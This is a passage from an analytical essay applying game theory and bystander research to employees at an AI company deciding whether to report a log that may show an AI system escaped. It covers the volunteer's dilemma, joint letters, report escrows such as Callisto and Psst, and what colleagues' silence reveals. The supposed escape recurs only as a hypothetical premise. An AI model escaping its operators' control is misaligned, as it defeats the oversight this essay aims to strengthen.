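More witnesses can help when some have less to lose by acting than others. Bergstrom (2017), in *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, considers drivers who pass a stranded traveler one after another. If the drivers are all alike and the road is busy enough, extra traffic makes each driver less likely to stop and leaves the traveler's expected wait unchanged. If some drivers lose less by stopping than others, extra traffic shortens the wait, because somebody with an hour to spare is likely to come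 along sooner. Weesie likewise finds that a larger group may be more likely to get a job done when its members are uncertain enough about what the others would lose by doing it and gain from having it done. The rule that more witnesses means more silence is therefore more reliable for ten engineers on the same contract than for a mixture of staff, outside testers and people about to leave.

A company can also create the difference itself by giving somebody the duty to report. That person then has more to lose by staying silent, because they may have to explain their silence later. The other nine also know whom to expect to report, which can be enough even if the duty carries no penalty.

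Making the lead responsible for reporting also gives the other nine a good reason to say nothing. With K/U at 0.2, each of them gains by staying quiet if they think the lead is less than 20 percent likely to fail to report. If the lead keeps quiet in the hope of a promotion and the others don't realize it, all ten stay silent. Assigning the duty to one person works only if the others can find out whether that person has reported.

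### Why caring about others is not enough

People can wait for someone else to act without being callous, as Ted Bergstrom points out in the American Economic Association's *Should I be a Good Samaritan?* (2017).

Suppose each of the ten employees cares about the other nine exactly as much as about themselves. In each person's eyes, silence now loses the group 10U, while a report still loses it K, so the ratio of the two losses falls from 0.2 to 0.02. With that ratio in the same formula, each person stays silent 65 percent of the time, and all ten stay silent 1.3 percent of the time. That is far below 17 percent, but a single selfish witness would still do better. The employees still want only one of them to report, because a second report would hurt somebody they care about and achieve nothing.

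Bergstrom (2017), in *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas*, looks for the rule people would choose for everyone if they didn't know their own costs. When costs are equal, the best such rule gives these same figures, so even if people agree on an ethical rule, there is still a chance that nobody speaks up unless the rule also specifies who should. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* reports a similar result in biology, where the problem persists among close relatives.

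Employees would stay silent even less often if they cared more about strangers. Someone who cared as much about the safety of each of millions of strangers as about their own would almost always speak up, because K would be tiny by comparison. Most people care less about strangers than that, and losing a salary matters a lot to them.

Some people volunteer without waiting because they want to do the good deed themselves. Bergstrom and colleagues call these people, the kind who built Wikipedia and Linux, "let-me-do-it types." To find them, the researchers put students in groups and gave everyone in each group $10 except one unlucky member. Anyone could offer to give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky student would receive the rest of a $10 payment. Students had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the first to do so paid. A student who only wanted the deed done should have waited until the last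 moment in case someone else volunteered, so volunteering immediately made sense only for a student who wanted to be the one who paid.

When volunteering cost $1, 22 percent of participants volunteered at the first instant if donors were anonymous, and 36 percent did if the researchers promised to name the donor to the room. At $4, the figures were 15 and 19 percent. Even the lowest figure is encouraging for a large group, because if 15 percent of people would volunteer immediately, ten randomly chosen people will include at least one of them about 80 percent of the time.

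But there are fewer such people when helping requires a greater sacrifice. Bergstrom and colleagues contrast bone marrow registries, which have attracted 20 million people worldwide, with kidney donation. About 5,400 living Americans donated a kidney in 2014, when about 100,000 people were on the waiting list. Raising an alarm that ends a career is probably closer to donating a kidney than to giving up $4.

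People who badly want to be the one who speaks also bring back the unilateralist's curse. They won't wait for a colleague to speak first, whether the system really escaped or a faulty log only made it look that way. The group gets someone willing to raise the alarm, but it loses some of its protection against false alarms.

### What this means for an insider

Many informed people may stay silent even when the danger is real. In Diekmann's game, an employee's nine colleagues are all certain of the danger, yet all nine stay silent with probability K/U, where K is what each would lose by speaking and U is what each would gain if anyone spoke. If the loss is 80 percent of the gain, that happens four times in five. So when speakers stand to lose a lot, the employee can't safely take their colleagues' silence as a sign that things aren't so bad. The more insiders would lose by raising an alarm,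 the less safely each can assume that somebody else will raise it.

In the equilibrium, speaking and keeping quiet are worth the same to each person, so game theory alone gives the insider no reason to prefer speaking. Diekmann notes in his original paper that the best choice depends on what the others do. But this indifference supports an ethical argument for speaking, because an employee who resolves to speak can make everyone else better off without being worse off on average. With ten people and K/U at 0.2, that employee gets 0.8U, the same as before. If the other nine don't change their behavior, their average payoff rises from 0.8U to about 0.97U.

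In Bostrom and colleagues' test for the curse, the other nine had decided against acting, which was a reason to doubt that acting was right. Here, the nine agree that somebody should act but are waiting for someone else to do it, so whether the alarm is raised depends on the employee.

### If nobody is sure the danger is real

The obvious objection is that the volunteer's dilemma assumes everyone knows the alarm is worth raising, whereas real employees looking at an ambiguous log do not. If they disagree about whether the log shows an escape, the unilateralist's curse applies as well, and their silence may mean that most of them correctly concluded it was a fault.

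Shared doubt can make the volunteer's dilemma worse. Suppose all ten think there is an even chance that the log is genuine. A true alarm would benefit each of them by 1, a false one would harm each of them by 0.2, and the speaker would lose a further 0.2 in either case. The expected benefit of an alarm to each person is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so a lone witness would still raise it. But the speaker's personal loss is now half the expected benefit, up from a fifth when they were sure the log was genuine, and the chance that nobody speaks rises from 17 to 46 percent. If the expected benefit fell below 0.2, even a lone witness would keep quiet. If it fell below zero, all ten would be right to keep quiet.

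Doubt gives people another reason to delay. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, studies investors who are unsure whether an investment will pay off and can wait to learn from others' experience. An employee who is unsure about the log may likewise wait to see what happens to the first colleague who mentions it.

People who receive alarms may doubt them and ignore the first one. Leo's *Complainer's Dilemma* shows why they might want more than one complaint before acting. Making it easier to complain encourages people to report real problems, but it also brings in trivial complaints, such as a petition asking President Obama to do the Hokey Pokey. Requiring more than one complaint can screen these out, but then some problems worth a complaint to the people affected never get one. If three people know of a problem and it takes two complaints to get action, nobody complains unless fixing it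 is worth more than twice the burden of complaining to each of them. In a very large group, it has to be worth more than about 2.7 times that burden. An employee whose manager is known to dismiss lone complaints has to worry about whether anyone else will join in, as well as about the burden of complaining.

The argument holds up best for checking. Somebody has to pull the network records and compare them with the log. This may take an afternoon and annoy a manager, but if the log turns out to be faulty, no false alarm has gone out. Employees who disagree about the danger can therefore still agree that one of them should look, yet each may leave it to the others. Ginzburg models this problem with voters who look for facts and share them with their contacts. In the model, having more contacts makes people better informed about things that are easy to check but worse informed about things that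 take a lot of work, because each person makes less effort when others might find the answer. Somebody at the company will probably check the time on the log entry. But finding out whether the system would escape again could take weeks, so each of the ten employees is most likely to leave that job to somebody else.

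## The case for deciding together

So far, each of the ten employees has decided alone whether to speak or wait for a colleague. A third option is for several people to decide together.

Deciding together could help with both the unilateralist's curse and the volunteer's dilemma. When the decision is joint, one person's mistake is not enough to raise the alarm. In the earlier example, where each of the ten had one chance in ten of misreading a harmless log, a false alarm was 65 percent likely because one report was enough. Requiring two reports lowers that chance to 26 percent, and requiring three lowers it to 7 percent. Acting jointly also spreads the personal risk. If all ten sign a report, an angry manager can't easily single one of them out for punishment, and once they have agreed to sign, none of them is waiting for someone else to do it.

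Deciding together doesn't guarantee that someone will act or that the evidence is accurate. After a group votes to raise an alarm, someone still has to send it, and having ten people sign a letter doesn't make the log it relies on any more accurate.

### Four ways to decide

Bostrom and colleagues' working paper covers four procedures. The most obvious is to pool information. One employee may know that the logging software has a bug, and another may remember who opened the permission. But pooling takes time, and people who could each act may not know about one another. Some people will also still disagree after everyone has shared what they know.

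The employees could instead agree to abide by a majority vote. A vote in effect follows the median opinion, so one wildly mistaken person can't swing it. It also reduces bias, as long as the voters aren't all biased in the same way.

If a real vote is impossible, an employee can imagine one and act only if most of the people able to act would vote in favor. This depends on knowing what colleagues think. An employee who assumes that everyone shares their alarm will act as they would have anyway, so the rule restrains the most alarmed person only if they realize that their colleagues are less alarmed.

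The last procedure is to defer to an existing institution, such as a law or a professional custom. Bostrom and colleagues cite a group of scientific journals that agreed, in the early 2000s, to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice on them. Deference fails when any one of several institutions can give permission. If every national government could license a risky project, the most enthusiastic government would decide for the world. The same would happen if employees at each AI company deferred to that company's own safety committee.

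The paper compares some of these rules in a simulation with five people. It includes an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide, but leaves out the imagined vote and deference to institutions. Majority voting came close to the payoff of people who knew the true value of every step. The tallest-decides rule and individual thresholds did nearly as well on average, without any communication. The paper plots payoffs, and the error rates below follow from its assumptions for a harmful step worth −1 and a good step worth +1.

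| Rule for five people | Harmful step taken | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each waits for an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Pool the estimates and follow the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A vote therefore gets most of the benefit of pooling. But these figures assume that people's errors are independent. If half the variance in each person's error comes from something all five share, such as the same misleading line in the log, a group that pools its estimates takes the harmful step about 10 percent of the time instead of 1.3 percent. The simulation also leaves out the personal risks of raising an alarm. Fear of a manager might influence votes cast in front of that manager, so insiders would probably need a secret ballot.

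### When company makes speaking cheaper

In the model by Amir and colleagues, the benefit to each person is 1, and if k people volunteer, each of them loses c^k. If c is 0.5, a lone volunteer loses 0.5, two lose 0.25 each, and ten lose about 0.001 each.

Suppose each of n people speaks with probability p. As in Diekmann's game, speaking and silence must be worth the same in equilibrium:

c(1 − p + cp)^(n−1) = (1 − p)^(n−1)

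The left side is a speaker's expected loss, given that others might also speak. The right side is a silent person's expected loss, which equals the chance that all the others stay silent. In the solution, each person stays silent with probability rc/(1 − r + rc), where r = c^(1/(n−1)). The table compares the chance that nobody speaks with the chance in the basic game, where the cost of speaking doesn't depend on how many others speak.

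| Lone speaker's loss (c) | Fixed cost, two people | Fixed cost, ten people | Falling cost, two people | Falling cost, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 78% | 58% | 73% |

When the penalty for speaking falls, somebody is always more likely to speak, but ten people do better than two only in the top row, where the penalty was fairly small to begin with. The results are least encouraging for alarms that could end a career.

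That may be partly an artifact of the formula, which Amir and colleagues chose because it is plausible and they could solve it. Under this formula, a high cost falls slowly, so a second speaker lowers a cost of 0.8 only to 0.64. A real company might be able to ruin one engineer but not ten, and the formula can't represent that. But the cost has to fall faster than it would if people divided it up. When Weesie and Franzen had volunteers split a fixed total equally, larger groups were still less likely to act.

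People in this model also still decide separately. If c is 0.5 and all ten agree to speak, they lose about 0.01 in total, far less than the 0.5 that one speaker would lose alone. Each could lose 0.001 less by dropping out, so they need an agreement, but the temptation is small. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) shows that sufficiently patient people who face the same problem repeatedly can sustain any efficient arrangement, because a defector permanently loses the others' cooperation. That result fits recurring tasks, such as a team's weekly chores, better than a one-time emergency, such as a single escaped system.

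Members have a further reason to be relaxed about large groups. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that when the burden of volunteering differs from person to person, the average member of a larger group is better off, even in cases where the group is less likely to get the job done. The public outside an AI company gains nothing when employees avoid that burden, and cares only whether somebody acts.

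### Letters, and lists that stay secret

A joint letter is the oldest way to raise an alarm together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites one from 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several current and former employees of leading AI companies signed it, along with other researchers.

Somebody has to collect names for a joint letter, and that can be the most dangerous step. If each colleague has a 5 percent chance of telling management, an employee who approaches all nine colleagues has a 37 percent chance of being reported before the letter is written. If only two people sign, the company may single them out as troublemakers.

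*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) analyzes a way around this, in which the names stay private until an agreed number of people have signed. A regulator, an independent lawyer or a group of trustees could check that the signers work at the company, hold their names, and publish the report only once it reaches that number. A larger group is safer because retaliation uses up managers' time and political capital. But the scheme needs a few committed people to sign early, a target high enough to protect the signers and low enough to reach, and an administrator whom everyone trusts to keep a failed list secret.

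### Reports that wait for a match

An escrow agent holds something for other people until agreed conditions are met. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed escrows for accusations, mainly of sexual harassment at universities. A student deposits a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only if someone else files one about the same person. Neither student has to face the accused alone. Neither knew that the other had complained, so they can't have copied each other unless they colluded.

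Ayres and Unkovic compare the victims' problem to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each hunter wants to go after the stag if the other will. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a person who knows that somebody else will act does nothing. An escrow is good at removing the fear of being the only one to report, but it does less about the hope that others will report instead. An employee who feels sure that two colleagues have already filed has little reason to add a third report.

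To see whether an escrow would lead to more investigations, Ayres and Unkovic asked professors and students for plausible figures and ran a simulation. It assumed that one victim in ten would complain directly if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 15 percent of the victims who would otherwise have kept quiet would use it, as would 5 percent of those who would otherwise have complained directly. The share of harassers who faced an investigation rose from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. For harassers with only one victim it fell slightly, from 10 to 9.5 percent, because a few complaints that would have been made directly stayed in the escrow. Nearly three-quarters of all deposits were never released, and this rose to 97 percent when the escrow required three matching complaints instead of two.

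The inputs were guesses, as the article says, but varying them shows where an escrow is likely to help. When 70 percent of victims would have complained directly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations. When 10 percent would have, it increased investigations, but the gain disappeared once about 30 percent of those direct complainants switched to the escrow. So an escrow suits situations in which several people know about the problem and most of them are silent.

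Ten witnesses to one event are more likely to produce matching reports than a harasser's two or three victims. If each witness had a 15 percent chance of depositing a report, at least two would do so 46 percent of the time, and at least three 18 percent of the time. But a match between two employees who read the same log would be weaker evidence than a match between two students who describe similar treatment by one professor. The students' reports are independent, while the employees may have been misled by the same faulty entry. Somebody would still have to check the log, because the match establishes only that two people are worried.

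The main real-world test has been Callisto, a nonprofit whose software let students record an assault, report it to their university, or have the university notified only if another student named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 15 percent of the records students entered for matching that year had a match, compared with 10 percent of those entered since 2015. Survivors who visited the site were six times as likely to report as those who didn't, but people who look up a reporting site are probably already more willing to report. For the following year, the New York Health Foundation counted only 280 records, 87 of them submitted for matching.

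Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, who studied Callisto as an example of organization design, write that it had trouble growing because universities put their reputations ahead of supporting survivors. In 2023 Callisto relaunched with a version that anyone with a US university email address could use without any university's approval. A company might be similarly reluctant to host an escrow for complaints about itself.

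Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, applies the idea to technology and government workers. TIME reported on the launch of its online "safe" in January 2025. A depositor can talk to a lawyer at once, or ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else reports a similar concern. If both consent, Psst puts them in touch. In one of its first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut carbon emissions. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder and whistleblower lawyer, told TIME that the company couldn't immediately tell which of them had provided the information. She had also noticed that whistleblowers who came forward in groups tended to fare better, though this may be partly because groups form around stronger cases.

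Matching can help employees combine their evidence, as well as give them the courage to come forward. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that technology companies increasingly divide up information so that no single employee sees all of a potential harm. Psst invites people to deposit fragments of information, even a single suspicious line of code. One of the ten employees might have the log and another the permission settings, and neither could judge the danger without the other's evidence.

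The Columbia Journalism Review reported a steady stream of submissions in the safe's first weeks. That is evidence of demand, but little evidence that matches lead to better warnings. In August 2025 Psst had five employees, who did the matching themselves. A lawyer held the key to the encrypted deposits, and an opponent could sue to get it. ASML, a Harvard lab, has since built prototypes that would require less trust. One splits each encrypted report among several servers, which release the pieces only when enough matching reports have arrived. Another lets people prove where they work without giving Psst their names, by sending a uniquely worded grocery list from their work email.

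*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes an escrow that lets each person choose how many matching reports must be released before or along with their own. An employee with savings might agree to be one of two, while a colleague on a work visa insists on being one of five. If four people ask to be one of two, two, three and four, all four reports are released. If they ask to be one of two, three, four and five, none are.

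### Whose vote counts?

Most of the officials with clearance to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, he would have kept the papers to himself. Bostrom and colleagues find this conclusion unpalatable. They reply that the vote could include people who could not have leaked anything, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, many of whom might have favored the leak.

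This is a large concession, because the result of an imagined vote now depends on whom the insider imagines voting. An insider who wants to speak can keep adding outsiders until the vote favors speaking. Yet leaving outsiders out is hard to defend when they bear most of the risk. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take an action favor it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They leave open who should vote, and note only that the people able to act are often the easiest group to identify.

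Restricting the vote to people who are able to act can also skew it, because some people are unable to act only because they had already decided the project was a bad idea. An AI company's staff doesn't include the researchers who refused to join or who resigned over safety, so a poll of current employees will tend to understate the worry among qualified people. There is also a case for excluding some people who could act. If one of the ten employees intends to call the newspaper whatever the result, the other nine may reasonably object to counting that person's vote.

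Deferring to insiders can also strengthen a group that already has too much power. An AI company's leadership could tell every critic to wait for a consensus and then prevent one from forming. This is a reason to have someone outside the company run the vote or the escrow, and perhaps to let a regulator represent the public, which can't vote on a log it has never seen.

### Colleagues who would rather not know

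Anyone who needs a colleague's support has to consider what that colleague would lose by giving it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service as a game between a whistleblower, managers and a group of colleagues. Colleagues who back up a report expose their own conduct to scrutiny, so they may withhold support even if they privately believe the report. They may even put together a documented competing account to make the whistleblower less credible. In the model, protecting people's jobs can lead to more reports without making managers more likely to uphold them.

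One of the ten employees may be the engineer who left a permission open. That engineer knows more than anyone about what the log means, but also has the strongest motive to call it a fault. An escrow would not help much, because the engineer would never make a deposit. Outside testers may be better people to ask, because they had no part in setting up the system.

Escrows can also be abused. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own details into Callisto to find out whether anyone has accused them. A company could likewise file a fake report to see who matched it. Callisto has a counselor check each report and speak to each person separately before putting anyone in touch, and an escrow for AI employees would need something similar.

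Waiting for a second report also delays action on the danger, and the server records that would settle the matter may be gone before it arrives. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors withdraw from the arrangement and complain directly at any time. If the company plans to ship its system in 30 weeks, an employee could deposit a report now and decide in advance to go to the board alone if nobody has matched it by week 10.

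Sometimes consulting colleagues is itself harmful. If the log shows how the system got out, and the same method would work against other companies, each colleague the employee consults is another person who could leak it. Bostrom and colleagues mention this as a limit on pooling information. The employee can still talk to the people who have already seen the log, or take it to a board member or official with the authority to see it. If even that is too risky, the employee can use a private threshold, which doesn't require talking to anyone.

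## What the silence of colleagues shows

An employee who can't safely consult anyone still knows that none of the other nine has raised an alarm. Their silence could mean that they looked at the log and weren't worried, which would favor restraint. But as the volunteer's dilemma suggests, they may be very worried and each waiting for somebody else to act. These explanations support opposite decisions, so the employee needs some idea of why the others are silent.

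### If nobody else would act

Both views consider the possibility that an employee is the only one who would act. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reason for the employee to doubt their own estimate, while in the volunteer's dilemma it is a reason to speak, because no one else will raise the alarm.

Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, models groups in which some people always plan for the worst case. In the dilemma, the worst case is that nobody else will speak, so these people always volunteer. In experiments that Guha cites, their share ranges from about 5 percent to just over half. Under the unilateralist's curse, however, a person who assumed that nobody else would speak, and took this as evidence of what the others believed, would keep quiet.

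*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* takes this reasoning further with an example in which scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. One of them thinks publication would do good, but notices that her decision matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others must all think it's a bad idea, so she decides to stay silent. Then she realizes that the others can reason this way too, and would stay silent whatever they privately thought. She can therefore learn nothing from their silence, so she goes back to her own judgment and decides to publish. The others do the same, which makes their silence informative again, so the argument starts over.

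The scientists' behavior is stable only when each one with a favorable impression publishes some of the time. If there are 15 scientists, their impressions are right 75 percent of the time, and they are equally concerned about publishing wrongly and withholding wrongly, each one with a favorable impression publishes about 15 percent of the time. Colleagues' silence is evidence of disagreement only to the extent that they would have acted on their own opinions.

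### A worked example

Suppose the ten employees don't share a log, and each runs a separate test of the system. In this example, with invented numbers, each has a 70 percent chance of seeing a warning sign if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance of seeing one by mistake if it isn't. Before the tests, the odds of danger are 1 to 1. One employee sees a sign, and the other nine say nothing.

1. A sign is seven times as likely if the danger is real (0.7 ÷ 0.1), so the employee's own result moves the odds to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 percent.
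2. Suppose each of the others would surely speak on seeing a sign. Then a silent colleague saw nothing, which has a probability of 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it isn't. Each silent colleague therefore divides the odds by three.
3. Nine of them divide the odds by 3^9, or 19,683. That leaves 7 ÷ 19,683, or about 0.0004 to 1, and the employee should assume that the sign was a mistake.
4. Now suppose each colleague who sees a sign would speak only one time in ten. If the danger is real, a colleague sees a sign and speaks with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and is silent with probability 0.93. If it isn't, the colleague speaks with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and is silent with probability 0.99. Each silent colleague multiplies the odds by 0.93 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.94.
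5. Nine of them multiply the odds by about 0.57, which leaves about 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

If s is the chance that a colleague who saw a sign would speak, the odds after nine silences are

7 × ((1 − 0.7s) ÷ (1 − 0.1s))^9

| Chance of speaking after seeing a sign (s) | Each silent colleague multiplies the odds by | Odds of danger after nine silences | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.0004 to 1 | 0.04% |
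| 75% | 0.51 | 0.02 to 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.2 to 1 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.85 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0% | 1 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |

The odds are even when s is about 31 percent. In this example, the scientists' circular argument would also settle at that rate if a false alarm and a missed danger were equally bad. Somebody would then report a real danger 92 percent of the time and an imaginary one 27 percent of the time.

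For comparison, each of ten people in the volunteer's dilemma spoke only about 16 percent of the time when the loss from speaking was a fifth of the benefit. At that rate, the odds would be about 2.7 to 1 after nine people stayed silent.

An employee will rarely know s, and even a little doubt about it matters a great deal. Suppose the employee is 90 percent sure that these colleagues always speak up when worried, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they are reticent and do so only one time in ten. If the danger is real, nine outspoken people would almost never all be silent (about once in 50,000 times), while nine reticent people would all be silent 52 percent of the time. Weighting these by 90 and 10 percent gives a 5.2 percent chance of complete silence. If there is no danger, the same calculation gives 44 percent. The silence therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 0.052 ÷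 0.44, or about 0.12, and leaves them at roughly 0.8 to 1.

That is a 45 percent chance of danger, compared with 0.04 percent for someone certain of the colleagues' candor. If the danger were real, it would be surprising for outspoken colleagues to all stay silent, so a worried employee who hears nothing from them should also wonder whether they are as outspoken as they seemed.

The value of s depends on whether colleagues looked, as well as on their candor. A colleague who was on vacation and never ran the test will also be silent. If only half the colleagues looked, and everybody who saw a sign would report it, the calculation is the same as for s = 50 percent.

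The silence of the other officials cleared to read the Pentagon Papers is weak evidence about whether Daniel Ellsberg was wrong to leak them. Those officials may have opposed a leak, but anyone who leaked the papers risked prison, so many of them would have kept quiet whatever they thought. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds that most of the people who chose not to leak the papers had been involved in what the papers revealed.

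### When everyone reads the same report

In the example each employee ran a separate test, which gave the group independent evidence. The original ten all read one log.

If ten people run separate tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a false sign, and everyone reports what they see, the risk of at least one false alarm is again 65 percent. If all ten instead read one report that has a 10 percent chance of being misleading, either all of them see a false sign or none do, so a false sign appears only 10 percent of the time. But when the report is misleading, nobody in the group can notice the error.

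Shared evidence also changes what silence can mean. If the employee saw the sign in a report that everybody read in the same way, the other nine saw it too. They are silent because they are waiting, are afraid, or have decided that raising an alarm isn't worth the trouble, so their silence leaves the odds of danger at 7 to 1.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when people rely on the same source. Ten independent signs would put the odds above 280 million to 1, but ten people who agree about one report leave them at 7 to 1. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinion from the same guru. A head count makes the guru's opinion look like a consensus, and anyone who acts against it look like a unilateralist, even if the other 10 percent follow many different gurus and all think this one is wrong. The commenter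 also cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to be more confident than any individual forecaster when forecasters who don't usually agree do.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because people read the same log with different knowledge. An engineer who knows that the logging software has a bug may see the alarming entry and say nothing. That engineer's silence deserves a lot of weight, while the silence of eight people who know no more about the software than the worried employee deserves very little, however senior they are.

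### Smoke in a room

In 1968 Latané and Darley tested how people react to an ambiguous danger when others are present by letting smoke into a room where people were filling out questionnaires. *Bystander Apathy*, an online essay, gives the results. 75 percent of the people who were alone left to report the smoke. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported it only 38 percent of the time. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it, and some stayed until the room was hazy.

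If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, at least one would have reported it 98 percent of the time. The actual figure was 38 percent, as expected if each person had only a 15 percent chance of reporting it.

A likelier explanation for this than the volunteer's dilemma is that people took the calm around them as evidence that nothing was wrong. The essay draws on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's account, in which people unsure about an emergency look to others for clues while trying to appear unruffled, so everyone sees calm faces. The volunteer's dilemma doesn't fit very well because reporting the smoke meant only a short walk, while anyone who stayed was sitting in it. Participants in the room with the two actors could also see that neither of them was about to get up.

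Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person is privately worried, sees that the others look calm, and wrongly concludes that they are not worried. It differs from waiting in the volunteer's dilemma, where people know that the others are worried. It also differs from real disagreement, although a participant in the smoky room would have had trouble telling the two apart.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Nine silences would leave the odds of danger at about 0.02 to 1 if employees spoke up as often as the people who were alone with the smoke, but at about 3 to 1 if they spoke up as often as people in the groups of three. A smoky room is very different from an AI company, but an employee who has also said nothing and thinks "I would have said something, so they can't have seen anything" may be wrongly assuming that colleagues speak up as often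 as people do when alone.

Surveys find the same kind of misperception outside the laboratory. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that people in every country underestimated how many others shared pro-climate views, by between 7.5 percent (Indonesia) and 20.8 percent (Brazil). *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that people in the United States underestimated support for major climate policies by nearly half.

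The gaps can be smaller at work. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compared 4,609 respondents' opinions on five workplace questions with what they thought most employees believed. The averages differed on all five, but only by 0.05 to 0.55 points on a four-point scale. The largest gap was over whether employees should disclose where they had been on vacation. So an insider shouldn't assume that every quiet colleague is alarmed.

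### Knowing what others know

Whether people wait also depends on who knows that somebody else has seen the problem. Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and others tested this in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016). Jarrett (2016) describes the game in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*. More than 2,000 people, recruited online and placed in groups of two or five, played for real money and imagined that they were market merchants earning $1 a day. On some days the manager needed one of them to help, and whoever helped lost half that day's earnings. If nobody helped, everybody lost the whole dollar.

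Sometimes a loudspeaker told all the merchants that the manager needed help. At other times a messenger told them privately, and the researchers varied what each merchant learned about the others' knowledge. Pinker describes the results in a 2025 book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist:

- Merchants who knew only that help was needed tended to volunteer.
- Merchants who also knew that the others knew, while the others had no idea that they did, tended to hold back.
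- One level further up, merchants knew that the others knew about them, and so might be holding back. They tended to volunteer again.
- At the next level they tended to hold back once more.
- After a loudspeaker announcement, the rate of volunteering fell in between.

After the announcement, people in groups of five helped less than people in pairs. In the other conditions, group size made little or no difference.

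Pinker gives the example of a tenant who overhears the landlord asking a neighbor to change the furnace filter. If the tenant leaves unseen, the neighbor has to do the job. Similarly, one of the ten employees might notice a colleague reading the log, say nothing, and leave the matter to that colleague.

All the merchants knew the manager needed help, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they doubt the danger. But it suggests whose silence an insider should take more seriously. A colleague who believes nobody else has seen the log has no one to wait for, so their silence is better evidence of disagreement (or fear). If the log was posted in a channel the whole team reads, each person can hope someone else will deal with it. And a colleague who saw the insider open the log may be waiting for the insider to act.

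Public knowledge has the opposite effect when people need each other's help. In four earlier experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard, Thomas, Pinker and others let participants work alone or try for a larger reward that required a partner. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) reports that about 15 percent tried to cooperate when they had only private knowledge of the opportunity, about 50 percent when they had some shared knowledge, and about 85 percent when it was common knowledge. An open meeting may therefore be a good way to gather signatures for a joint letter but a poor way to find one person to check the server records.

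People also misjudge how public their knowledge is. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos of events such as two security guards seeing a coffee spill. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that each could have endlessly nested beliefs about what the other knew. When each guard saw it privately, without knowing about the other, 17.5 percent still agreed, although nothing in the video justified it. An employee who makes this mistake about a log that people opened one by one at their desks may wait for colleagues to raise the alarm when each of them thinks they are the only reader.

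### Asking them

The simplest way to find out why colleagues are silent is to ask them. In the worked example, one colleague's honest answer changes the odds more than the silence of nine who speak up one time in ten. The odds start at 7 to 1. They rise to 49 to 1 if the colleague also saw a sign, and fall to 2.3 to 1 if the colleague looked and saw nothing. The nine silences lowered them only to 4 to 1.

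A private poll of all nine colleagues would nearly settle whether the danger is real. On average, six would have seen a sign if it were and one if it weren't. If two of them had also seen a sign, the odds of real danger would be about 0.16 to 1, and if three had, about 3.3 to 1. But this works only if their evidence is independent. If everybody read the same report, whoever runs the poll should ask what each person knows that isn't in it.

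A poll needs at least two questions to separate disagreement from waiting, such as whether the person thinks the danger is real and whether they would report it if they knew nobody else would. Someone who answers yes to both is waiting for a colleague to report it, while someone who answers no to both probably disagrees that there is a danger. A person who believes in the danger but wouldn't report it even if nobody else would is likely to be afraid of the consequences, and reassurance about the evidence won't change that.

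People should answer anonymously and before hearing anyone else's answer. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, which considers whether engineers can learn a community's norms by asking its members, points out that pluralistic ignorance is hard to detect because people who think they're alone in an opinion tend to hide it. In a show of hands in front of the manager, people could hold back because others do, as in the smoky-room experiment.

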